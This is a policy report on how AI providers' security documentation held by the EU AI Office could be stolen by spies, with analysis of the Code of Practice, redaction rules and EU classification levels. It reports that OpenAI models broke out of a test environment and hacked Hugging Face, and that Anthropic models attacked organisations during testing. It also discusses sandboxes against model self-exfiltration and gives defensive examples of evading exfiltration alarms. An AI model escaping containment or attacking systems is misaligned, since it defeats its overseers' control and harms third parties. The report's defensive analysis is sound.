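# The EU AI Office as an espionage target for AI providers' security details

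## What AI companies must tell the European Commission about their security

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to protect those models from theft. It makes the European Commission, the EU's executive body, responsible for checking that they do, so the companies send the Commission written accounts of their defences. A foreign intelligence service that cannot easily break into a company might instead steal that company's account from the Commission and use it to plan a better attack. The law has no single term for everything the Commission holds about how one company protects its models, so this report calls it the company's *security file*.

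### Model weights, and why a state would want them

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is a long computation that repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. The trained model then computes every answer from the user's input and those same numbers. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips and software can run the model. Although the weights are expensive to produce, a trillion of them at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

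The most obvious reason for a state to steal a model's weights is that running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. A country that could not build a leading model, or could only build one a year late, may still be able to run a stolen one.

Control over the model is probably the bigger gain for a thief. Customers use the model through the company's servers, where the company can refuse requests, log them and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards. The thief can retrain it until it stops refusing, use it for cyberattacks without being monitored, or study it for flaws in the products that rivals have built on it. The company cannot recall the stolen copy.

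Stolen weights become outdated as better models are released. A state that wants to keep up would have to steal repeatedly, which is one reason it might value a description of the defences as well as a single set of weights.

### Who owes the duty

The Act puts its duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the company is based outside the EU. Only providers of a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, the Act's most capable class, must secure their models. According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of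 the most advanced models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model doesn't belong in the class. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold in July 2025, though their makers have since replaced all four.

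Article 55(1)(d), in the copy that the law firm Mishcon de Reya hosts, requires these providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble extends this protection, where appropriate, to the model's entire lifecycle (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*) and applies it whether the provider offers the model alone or inside a product (the European Commission's *Recital 114*). In its answers, the Commission lists theft first among the things the protection should prevent.

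The meaning of "adequate" is left open. A provider that can keep out only a lone criminal could claim to have adequate security, and so could one that can keep out a foreign intelligence service. A supervisor would want providers to state in writing which kinds of attacker they can keep out.

Open-source providers get no exemption once their model is in the systemic-risk class. But nobody needs to steal weights that a provider has published, and the security measures in the EU's voluntary code for providers apply only until the weights are public (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The espionage risk therefore mostly concerns models whose weights stay private.

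### The AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It has no separate legal personality, so when it demands a document or proposes a fine, the Commission is acting.

The AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave some time before August 2026. She added that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A Commission page describing the Office lists more than 125 staff in six units, which looks like an older count. Other counts of the safety unit are 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 40 in September (The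 New York Times, cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

As enforcement began, the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employed 71 people, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across the two during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). Around the same time, McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported 38 additional people. These may well be the same recruits, so adding the two figures could count them twice. With every post filled, the two units would have roughly 110 people. The non-profit Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

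A spy would care about how many people can open a given provider's security file. That number is smaller than the headcounts of the Office and its units and can't be worked out from them.

### From one line of law to a set of documents

Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states later confirmed it as an adequate voluntary tool. Its safety and security chapter turns "adequate protection" into documentation requirements for providers that follow the code.

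The two most important documents are the *Framework* and the *Model Report*. The Framework is a provider's standing account of how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across all its models. The Model Report describes a single model's risks, the protections around the model, and why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. According to the Overview of the Code, signatories must give the AI Office the complete, unredacted Framework and submit a Model Report before each release. A company therefore can't use the simplest way to protect sensitive details in its Framework, which is to black them out.

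Other papers reach the Commission by other routes:

| What the provider sends | When |
|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that the model will meet it |
| Framework | Within five business days of confirming it, and again after each update |
| Model Report | Before release, with updates as the risks change |
| Report of a serious incident | On a deadline set by severity, for example two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure |
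| Answer to a formal request | When the Commission asks |

Signing the Code is optional, but CSET saw a strong incentive to sign because regulators would treat adherence as a demonstration of compliance. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support and Meta refused to sign. But the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page tells non-signatories to report how they intend to comply and to use EU SEND, the same web platform signatories use for their Frameworks and Model Reports.

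Very little of this becomes public. Signatories to the Code need to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only under limited conditions. CSET criticised this for limiting public scrutiny, but it also gives spies a reason to break into the Commission, which holds the unpublished full versions.

### What changed in August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them, and the AI Office worked with providers informally, treating Code signatories that fell short as acting in good faith. That ended on 2 August 2026. (Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.)

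The Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). McNeil adds that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation.

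The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models about their Article 55 duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know that the laboratories had good cybersecurity and physical protection, and above all how they would stop humans or an AI from stealing the model. A company that ignores such a request gets a second one, and after that risks a fine.

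The mention of an AI as the thief was topical. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. By late November its questions covered how the companies had changed their security practices in response, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had received both companies' replies and was assessing them. Formal investigations could open that month or in January.

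The Commission now holds security answers from at least two leading providers. If those answers address the questions, they describe defences that the companies have only just rebuilt. The Commission will probably receive more such information. In an open letter that Uuk also summarised, several civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for instance on computing use and test results. If the Commission extended such checks to security, it might well hold more detail about providers' defences.

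### The concern as four claims

The worry about espionage is easy to state loosely and hard to assess in that form. It comes apart into four claims:

1. The security file contains things that would help an attacker.
2. Someone can rob the Commission of it.
3. Robbing the Commission adds something to attacking the provider directly.
4. Providers who expect such a theft tell the Commission less.

Each claim in this chain is best tested separately, because each rests on different evidence and any of them could be false. The first depends on how much detail the Code requires. General statements about encryption and access control would hold little interest for a professional attacker. The second depends on the Commission's systems and its history of intrusions. Confidentiality law matters less to the second claim, because it binds officials but does not stop intruders.

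People often skip the third claim. An intelligence service skilled enough to steal from the Commission might also be able to steal from the provider, where it would find the model weights and better, more recent information about how they are protected. Stealing the Commission's file matters only if the file saves the attacker time, reveals a weakness the attacker would otherwise have missed, or lowers the chance of getting caught.

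The fourth claim differs from the others because it depends only on what providers believe. If a provider's security team thinks the Commission leaks, the team will write vaguer documents, whether or not anyone has ever stolen one. This weakens supervision, because the Commission must then judge the "adequate level" of protection from documents that omit the information it needs. A provider with weak security also has a reason to pretend to have this fear, since vague documents would hide the weakness.

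### Spies and extortionists

Two kinds of thief might steal a security file, and they have opposite aims. One is an extortionist, who copies the data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The threat works only if the victim knows about it, so the extortionist reveals the theft, often within days. If nobody pays, the data may appear online for anyone to download.

A stolen description of a provider's defences is useful only while those defences stay the same. A provider that learns of the theft can move the model weights, fix the weakness and monitor the route of attack that the file revealed. A competent intelligence service would therefore copy the file, leave the original in place and keep the theft secret.

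The publicly known breaches of any institution are the ones that somebody noticed or announced, so the record over-represents extortion compared with espionage. Years without a leaked security file would therefore be weak evidence that no spy has one. An extortion case is still relevant to espionage, because it proves that a way in existed, and a spy may have used it earlier without being noticed.

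If an extortionist publishes a provider's security documents, the provider knows which pages have leaked and can start changing the measures they describe, though every other attacker can now read them too. The provider may not learn that a spy has taken the documents until its model weights have also been stolen. Even then, it would struggle to show that the attacker's knowledge came from the Commission's copy and not from its own network.

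## Sorting a security file by what it would tell an attacker

How much a stolen security file would help an attacker depends on which pages the thief gets. Much of the file probably repeats precautions that anyone can read in the Code of Practice. But a few pages may describe a weakness the provider has not fixed yet.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories must write about their security. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the official copy of the safety and security chapter and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission should therefore end up with files that follow the same template for most of the leading Western developers.

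### What the Code puts in the file

The Framework contains the least detail about security. Measure 1.1 asks for a "high-level description" of the provider's processes and of the security measures it would need at each risk tier (a level of danger that the provider defines in advance). METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has put a sample Framework into the public domain, so the outline of such a document is not secret. A spy might learn more from the forecasts, in which the provider has to estimate when it will have a model that passes into a higher tier, and give its reasons. The forecasts show roughly when there will be a better model to steal and what protection the provider thinks it will need by then.

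The Framework also sets out who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and gives providers a detailed checklist for dividing them up. This information is of limited use to a spy because the Code's examples are posts such as head of research or chief risk officer, and the names of the people who hold them are usually public. An attacker would care more about the engineers who can access the weights, and the Code doesn't require providers to name them.

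Most of the security content is in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3 the provider has to describe:

- its *Security Goal*, which states the attackers its defences are supposed to stop
- all the security measures it has put in place
- how those measures meet the goal, including how far they follow outside guidance such as the research institute RAND's report on securing model weights
- why it has departed from any of the measures that the Code lists, and how its substitute does the same job

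It is unclear how much detail this requires. The drafters asked for a "high-level description" of some things and a "detailed description" of others, but only a "description" of security measures. Under one of the chapter's recitals, the level of detail should be in proportion to the risk. Providers must therefore give the fullest descriptions for the most dangerous models, which are the ones a spy would most want.

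Some of the most revealing pages may be reports by independent outsiders who have reviewed the provider's security. Measure 7.4 requires the provider to include any such reports that are available. Reviewers write mainly for the provider's own engineers, who need to know exactly what is wrong to fix it. But the Code calls for an outside review only where the provider lacks enough expertise of its own. The provider also has to give the Commission a report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so its contract with the reviewer could keep the report out of the file.

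The Model Report must also outline any new or substantially changed security measures the provider plans for future models. These plans show an attacker which protections are not yet in place. If a provider writes that it will log every copy of its weights by June, a reader in March knows that some copying goes unlogged.

Providers report serious incidents separately. Under Measure 9.2, these reports should cover the chain of events that led to the incident and its root cause, including "any failures or circumventions" of the provider's protections. Copying of the weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself, counts as a serious breach under the Code, and the provider has five days to report its model's involvement. That initial report doesn't need to include the root cause. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks and add the root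 cause as it becomes available. The provider must submit the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

By the time of the final report, the provider has taken corrective action and the attack route described should be closed, but an update on an unresolved incident may describe one that is still open. The four-weekly updates could well be the most dangerous documents in the file, even if they are useful to a thief for only a few weeks.

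The AI Office may not receive many formal incident reports. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. When a provider explains an incident in emails or meetings instead of a formal report, the Commission may still hold the sensitive details, scattered across correspondence where they are harder to protect.

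Measure 10.1 covers what the provider must keep ready in case the AI Office asks. It requires a "detailed description" of the model's architecture, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, which are protections against harmful behaviour or misuse of the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The list does not include security mitigations, the protections against theft. The omission keeps the most sensitive detail out of the standard package, but it doesn't put that detail beyond reach. A later paragraph of the same measure lets the AI Office ask for evidence of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" behind the provider's handling of systemic risk, and the Code's glossary counts security mitigations as part of that handling. The provider can wait for a request before compiling this evidence. The AI Office therefore has a good deal of control over how dangerous its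 own files become, because it decides what to ask for. (Its legal powers to demand information, and to reach a provider's infrastructure and source code, go further than the Code.)

### What a provider may black out

Each kind of document has its own rule on redaction:

| Document | What the provider may remove |
|---|---|
| Framework (Measure 1.4) | Nothing |
| Model Report (Measure 7.7) | Only what national security law obliges it to remove |
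| Serious incident report (Measure 9.2) | Only what other EU law obliges it to remove |
| Published summaries (Measure 10.2) | Whatever would weaken its safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information |

Providers must send Model Reports without redactions "unless they are required by national security laws". A provider therefore can't redact a page because it judges the page too dangerous to send, or to protect trade secrets. The national security law need not be European, as long as it binds the provider. An American company could rely on an American statute that forbade it to disclose some detail, and the Commission would then have to judge the company's security without that detail.

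In published summaries, by contrast, the provider may cut anything that would help an attacker. A thief who stole the original could compare it with the public summary to learn what the provider considered too dangerous to publish.

The ban on redaction stops a provider from blacking out a paragraph about how its staff access the weights, but it doesn't stop the provider from writing a vaguer paragraph in the first place. The Code has only general standards against such vagueness, such as the requirement to explain how the measures meet the Security Goal. It is harder for a provider to make an outside reviewer's report vague, because someone else has already written it.

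The security pages can also arrive after the model's release. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days after releasing the model. The interim report has to justify the release but doesn't have to list the security measures.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy captures a full description of how it works. Its users should need to protect only the key, a short secret that they can change at any time. Cryptographers still design ciphers this way and publish the designs so that others can look for flaws. By this argument, it should not matter much if an attacker reads a provider's security file.

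The Code, for example, lists encryption with at least 256-bit security for stored model weights, and a security file that names such a cipher gives an attacker no practical help. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. An attacker who knew the cipher and could test a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Someone who steals the key can read the weights at once, but a provider has no reason to put the key in a report to a regulator.

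Applied to a whole company, the principle implies that a leaked document can endanger the weights only if they were already in danger, because an attacker could have found the same weakness without it. The harm a leaked file can do depends on how weak the defences are, so a provider that complains about leaks should fix the weakness instead.

This argument has some merit, but it fits a company less well than a cipher. Cryptographers can study a cipher for years before anyone relies on it, and it then stays the same. A company's network changes every week as engineers add machines, suppliers ship updates and people join or leave. It will always contain some faults that the provider knows about but hasn't repaired. A description of such a fault works rather like a key, since it is short and lets its holder in. But Kerckhoffs wanted keys that users could change at will, and a provider may need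 weeks or months to repair a fault. The provider also sees no reason to hurry until it knows that the description has leaked.

Searching a network for a fault takes time, and the defenders may notice any probe. An attacker who reads about the fault in a stolen file can skip much of the probing, so the file has value even if the attacker would have found the fault eventually.

Kerckhoffs's principle also fits alarms poorly, even when they work as intended. Suppose an alarm goes off when a server sends out more than 10 gigabytes in a day, and the model's weights take up two terabytes. An attacker who doesn't know the limit has to guess how fast to copy, and could set off the alarm or take years to finish. An attacker who has read the limit in a stolen file can stay just below it and finish in about 200 days. The provider could lower the limit to one gigabyte a day, so that even an attacker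 who knew it would need more than five years, by which time the model would be obsolete. That would satisfy the principle, but it might get in the way of ordinary work.

The Code itself relies on openness where it reveals little to attackers. Appendix 4 includes bug bounties, which pay members of the public for reporting faults, but only for public-facing software, which outsiders can attack anyway. The Code doesn't ask providers to open their internal networks to the public.

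The principle is still useful for testing each page of a security file by asking what the provider would have to change if that page leaked.

### Generic controls, specific choices and open gaps

That test sorts the contents into three groups. The lifetimes below are rough estimates, and individual items will vary a lot.

| Group | Examples | What the provider would have to change after a leak | How long the information stays useful |
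|---|---|---|---|
| Generic controls | Multi-factor sign-in, encryption, software updates | Nothing | Years, but it is worth almost nothing |
| Choices specific to the provider | Where the weights are, which substitute measures it uses, how many people have access | Little at once, since changes are slow and costly | Months to years |
| Gaps, findings and names | Unrepaired faults, test results, staff with access, security suppliers | The fault itself, or the protection around the people named | Days to months for a fault, and often years for a person or supplier |

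Generic controls are the ones in Appendix 4 of the Code, where each item pairs an objective with a measure that achieves it. For example, providers should use multi-factor authentication and strong passwords to prevent unauthorised access to the network. They should also keep a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, encrypt the copies and restrict entry to data centres. The appendix also lists background checks on staff with access to unreleased weights, sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out, and tools that detect intruders.

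A thief who reads that a provider does all this learns only that it follows a public list, which an attacker would have assumed anyway. The exceptions are items that the Code requires only "as appropriate", such as confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while the processor works on it. An attacker could not assume that a given provider uses it for its weights, so the file would reveal something new by saying whether it does. A thief would also learn something if the file lacked an item that a reader would expect to find.

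Details specific to the provider are more useful to an attacker, who can plan around them. They include the Security Goal, the substitute measures that the provider has to justify, and anything about how it has arranged its own systems. A single item, such as the name of a cloud host, may be harmless or already public, but together they can show an attacker which sites hold the weights and which teams work with them, so that the attacker can ignore the rest of a large company. This information stays useful because the provider can't move to another data centre within a week of discovering a leak, and some of its choices depend on chips or buildings that it will use for years.

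Gaps, findings and names are worth the most to an attacker, since they save the work of finding a weak point. A description of an unrepaired fault is the clearest case, but it also loses its value fastest. Once the provider has repaired the fault, the description is of little use, though it may still hint at the kinds of mistake the provider makes. Information about people and suppliers stays useful longer. An engineer who can open the weights this year may well be able to next year, and a spy can approach that engineer outside work, where the provider's tools can't detect the contact. Replacing a supplier of security software can take a year or more.

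The Code directly asks for little of the information in this last group. Most of it gets into the file through documents that were not written to keep secrets from a thief, such as an outside review, an incident timeline, or a hurried reply to an AI Office question. Someone checking a file before it goes to Brussels should probably look hardest at the attachments.

These lifetimes apply to a spy who gets in only once. The Code requires an updated Model Report at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, unless an exception applies, and each update comes with a log of what has changed and why. A spy who keeps access to the Commission's copy therefore gets fresh information and can use the log to find it. The spy could also compare versions to see how long the provider tends to leave a fault unfixed.

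### Defences built for ten people and a million euros

The Security Goal deserves a closer look, because it may reveal that the provider never planned to stop a state at all.

Measure 6.1 requires the goal to cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The glossary defines non-state external threats as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. These attackers have major attack infrastructure of their own but start with no access to the target. A capable criminal group fits this definition, but the intelligence service of a large state can assign more people, wait longer and spend many times as much.

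The definition of insider threats includes disgruntled employees, models that copy themselves out, and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, so it covers some of what states do. But Measure 6.1 doesn't name states. A provider that expects a state to attack it has to plan for that under "other expected threat actors". The provider first judges for itself whether to expect such an attack, and should take account of how capable its models are. The AI Office could disagree with a provider that claims to expect none, and probably should if the provider has the most capable models.

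A security file may therefore describe, accurately and in full, defences that a foreign intelligence service could get through without it. Such a file would save the service some time and lower its chance of getting caught, but it wouldn't determine whether the service succeeded. If a provider has built its defences to stop states, the service might fail without inside knowledge, and a description of one remaining gap could let it succeed. The file is thus worth most to a state when the provider's security is good but not perfect. How likely a stolen file is to change the outcome is a separate question from what it contains.

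### One entry at three levels of detail

An invented example shows how the amount of detail changes what each reader learns. Suppose that a provider has to describe who can access its weights. It might write:

> Only authorised staff can access model weights. They use multi-factor authentication, and we review the list of authorised staff every six months.

Everything in this entry is already in Appendix 4, including the six-month figure, so an attacker learns nothing useful from it. The AI Office learns that the provider claims to follow the Code, but not how many people have access or whether anyone has tested the control. If every entry looked like this, the Office could check little beyond whether the file was complete.

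The provider could write this instead:

> Fourteen people can read the unencrypted weights, down from 61 last year. Each session needs a hardware security key and the approval of a colleague from another team. In spring, four outside testers spent six weeks trying to get around these controls. They did not reach the weights but reported two weaknesses. We have repaired one and will repair the other by 30 September.

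With these details, the AI Office can compare the figure of fourteen people with those at other providers and ask in October whether the second repair has happened. It can also check the test against the Security Goal. Four testers for six weeks is 24 person-weeks. The Code's outside attacker has ten people for several months, or about 130 person-weeks if "several" means only three. The test was much weaker than the attack the provider says it can stop, so the Office can ask for a longer one.

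An attacker would also learn from the entry that the group to target is small, that a stolen password won't be enough, and that some weakness will stay open until the end of September. But the entry leaves out where the weakness is and who the fourteen people are. The repair date helps the attacker most, and the provider could give it to the Office by phone instead.

At the third level the provider adds the rest:

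> Annex B lists the fourteen people with their teams and offices. One weakness remains open: the maintenance account on our second storage cluster can be used without a colleague's approval. Our monitoring team does not yet receive logs from that cluster.

This is by far the most useful of the three to an attacker. It identifies an account that bypasses the main control, on a system nobody monitors, and fourteen people who might be tricked, bribed or threatened.

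The AI Office also learns here that the open weakness defeats the approval step. It had no way of knowing this from the second-level entry, where "two weaknesses" sounded like routine findings. A provider that wanted to hide a serious problem could write a truthful second-level entry and rely on nobody asking for more detail.

But the two readers need different parts of the third entry. The Office doesn't need the names in Annex B, only the number of people and perhaps how the provider vets them. It also needs to know the effect of the weakness, but not which cluster is affected. The provider could state that effect in one sentence: "One account can currently read the weights without a second person's approval, and we would not see it happen." An attacker who stole that sentence would know that such an account exists but would still have to find it.

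## Choosing a marking: EU classified and sensitive non-classified information

Once a provider's security file reaches the Commission, its marking determines which computers may hold it, who may open it and whether an official can email it to a colleague. The Commission has two categories for confidential documents. *EU classified information* (EUCI) has four levels of secrecy, each with binding rules on people, rooms and computers. *Sensitive non-classified information* is the tier below and covers other information the Commission has to protect, under much looser rules. A security file falls under the looser rules unless someone decides to classify it.

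### The four levels of classified information

*Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (European Commission, 2015) sets out the basic rules. The classification level depends on how much harm could follow if an unauthorised person read the information. The table gives only the English half of each official marking. For example, the full marking for the lowest level is RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED.

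| Level | What a leak could do | Who may read the document | Where paper copies stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU RESTRICTED | Disadvantage the EU or a member state | Staff with a need to know, after a briefing | Locked office furniture in an area with controlled entry |
| EU CONFIDENTIAL | Harm their essential interests | Vetted staff with a need to know and authorisation for this level | A safe or strong room in a secured area |
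| EU SECRET | Seriously harm their essential interests | As above, with authorisation for this level | A safe or strong room in a secured area |
| EU TOP SECRET | Cause "exceptionally grave prejudice" to their essential interests | As above, with authorisation for this level | A guarded or alarmed safe or strong room, in an area approved for this level |

All four tests concern the interests of the EU or its member states. Damage to a company counts only if it also harms those interests, which matters for a provider whose headquarters and most of whose shareholders are in the United States.

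*Need to know* means that readers may open a document only if they need it for a particular task, even if they have the right clearance.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/1962* (2019) sets the rules for handling EU RESTRICTED documents. Readers are briefed on the rules and acknowledge that they are responsible for protecting the document, but they do not undergo a background check. Staff may not send the document by ordinary email, print it on a standard office printer or open it on a personal device. They must close the office door while working on it and keep the screen turned away from windows.

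Readers need security clearance for information marked EU CONFIDENTIAL or higher. Their home country's authorities investigate their loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability, and the Commission can then authorise access for up to five years. In exceptional cases, it can authorise access sooner, after preliminary checks, for up to six months.

*Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/1961* (2019) bans email for EU CONFIDENTIAL and EU SECRET documents. It also requires a registry to log when each document arrives or leaves, who receives it, how many copies circulate and how staff destroy it. After a leak, investigators could use the log to work out who had a copy. EU RESTRICTED documents that stay inside the European Commission don't need this log.

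At every level, staff may use only computer systems that the Commission's security authority has *accredited*, meaning it has checked the system's security plan and set the highest level the system may handle. Encryption products need approval too. From EU CONFIDENTIAL upwards, equipment must also be protected against eavesdroppers who pick up the faint signals it gives off.

The biggest practical step is therefore from EU RESTRICTED to EU CONFIDENTIAL, the first level that requires vetting, secured storage and registries. EU SECRET adds fairly little. Each copy has a number if several circulate, someone has to witness a copy's destruction, and a commercial courier may not carry a copy across a border.

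Nothing seems to have replaced these rules. A paper from the Council of the European Union still cites Decision 2015/444 as the Commission's rules for classified information in a planned EU investment fund.

### Who can classify a provider's document

A provider can't classify information, because only an *originator* can set the level. Decision 2015/444 limits originators to EU institutions and agencies, member states, third states (countries outside the EU) and international organisations. If a company marks its Model Report EU SECRET, the label has no legal effect, though the official who opens the report should ask why it is there. A company can produce EU classified information under a classified contract with the Commission, but the Commission then counts as the originator, and answering the AI Office's questions doesn't create such a contract.

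The Commission can very probably classify what a provider sends, although no article explicitly says so. By definition, an originator's authority covers information that enters the EU's structures as well as information created there, and a provider's security file enters because the Commission requires it. Decision 2019/1962 also allows a document's drafter and originator to be different. Officials must consider whether each paper they write themselves needs a classification, so the AI Office could certainly classify its own assessment of a provider's weaknesses.

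Information should get its marking as soon as someone produces it, but a provider writes its file on its own network and sends it before any official has seen it. By the time an official sees it, an unclassified copy has passed through every system on the way. The provider also keeps the original, and the Commission's internal rules probably don't govern how a company in California stores its own papers. It would help if the provider first told the AI Office that it has a list of open weaknesses, so that the Office could choose a level and a suitable channel before the provider sends the list.

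The originator keeps control of a document after it is classified. Anyone else who wants to declassify it, use it for a new purpose or pass it outside the Commission needs the originator's written consent. For a provider's list, this *originator control* would belong to the Commission, so the list would be better protected but the provider could not veto who reads it. The rules also require the Commission to inform the originator if a classified document leaks, but since the Commission would be the originator, this would not oblige it to inform the provider.

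A member state can also be an originator. In principle, a French provider could give its list to a French authority, which could classify it under French law and pass it to the Commission. The Commission would then have to protect the list at the equivalent EU level, and France would have the veto. But the AI Office might not welcome having a government between it and a provider it supervises.

### Material that another country has classified

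An American provider may hold information that the US government has classified, such as an intelligence agency's warning about hackers in the provider's network. Few of the provider's own security papers would qualify for classification, because the US system normally covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

The provider can't just attach such a warning to its Model Report. Giving classified information to a foreign official without permission is a crime in the United States, and the Code of Practice allows redactions in cases like this. The lawful route is from government to government. The agreement on the security of classified information that the EU and the United States signed in 2007 covers what one side has classified and passes to the other, but it doesn't protect a company's trade secrets.

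Under Decision 2019/1961, staff must register a classified document from a third country, normally through the registry of the Commission's Secretariat-General. They then protect it at the equivalent EU level under the agreement with that country. An American document marked Secret would get the protection of EU SECRET. The United States no longer has a level called Restricted, so the lowest EU level has no direct American counterpart.

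The US government would remain the originator, so the Commission would need its written consent to share the document with a member state or to use it for a purpose the US had not agreed to. If the document came as a warning about hackers, the Commission would probably need further consent before citing it as grounds for a fine. The AI Office could therefore use American intelligence to decide what to ask a provider, but the same intelligence could still be hard to use in a formal case.

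### Sensitive non-classified information

The lower tier covers information that the Commission must protect because of a legal duty or because the content is sensitive. It is defined in Article 9 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/443* (2015), which the EU's official law database lists as in force. The tier includes anything under professional secrecy, the duty of EU officials not to reveal confidential business information they learn through their work. A provider's security file belongs in this tier as soon as it arrives, even without a label, because Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to keep it confidential.

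Only people with a need to know may receive sensitive non-classified information. The systems that hold it must follow the Commission's general IT security rules, but they don't need the accreditation that classified documents require, and readers don't need clearance. Staff add a marking and handling instructions only when they think the information needs them. An official who loses or leaks the information may face disciplinary action.

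How much protection the marking adds depends on the handling instructions. Several other EU bodies use the marking SENSITIVE, and their instructions give an idea of what to expect, though the Commission's may differ. The European Labour Authority (ELA, 2024) limits access to people who need the document for official purposes and allows no other security marking. The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO, 2025) calls for electronic copies to be kept on platforms that only the intended readers can open, and paper copies in a locked office or cupboard "where possible". The European Food Safety Authority's instructions (EFSA, 2023) also apply to outsiders who receive a document.

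These are sensible precautions against carelessness, but a locked cupboard would only briefly delay a foreign intelligence service. The marking could even help a spy, because the document may stay on ordinary systems, where an intruder with enough access could search for the word SENSITIVE.

### One regulation for every EU body

EU institutions and agencies each have their own version of these rules. In March 2022 the Commission proposed a single regulation for all of them, COM(2022) 119. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119*, the regulation would sort non-classified information into three levels: public use, normal and sensitive non-classified. If the AI Office had to share part of a security file with another EU body, both would follow the same rules under the regulation.

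More than four years later, the proposal is still a draft. In June 2022, the member states' ambassadors told the Council's security committee to address eight areas of concern about classified information, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). In 2025, the committee endorsed a section on managing classified information, but it was still revising other parts in 2026. The Austrian Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists five documents between April and October about one new article on classified meetings, with another committee meeting due on 5 November. The European Parliament also has to agree. BILL's *Information security in the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union*, an unofficial tracker, shows the proposal at first reading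 there, with no activity since October 2025.

Some opponents think the EU is already too secretive. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, warns that the proposal could replace "transparency by design" with "confidentiality by design".

Change may come sooner from the Council, which is replacing its own rules on classified information. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025) contains the final consolidated text, and by October 2026 officials were drafting a declaration for the minutes. The new rules won't bind the European Commission. But the Commission committed itself to standards equivalent to the Council's in the preamble to Decision 2015/444, so it may well update its own rules to match.

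### Which level a security file would meet

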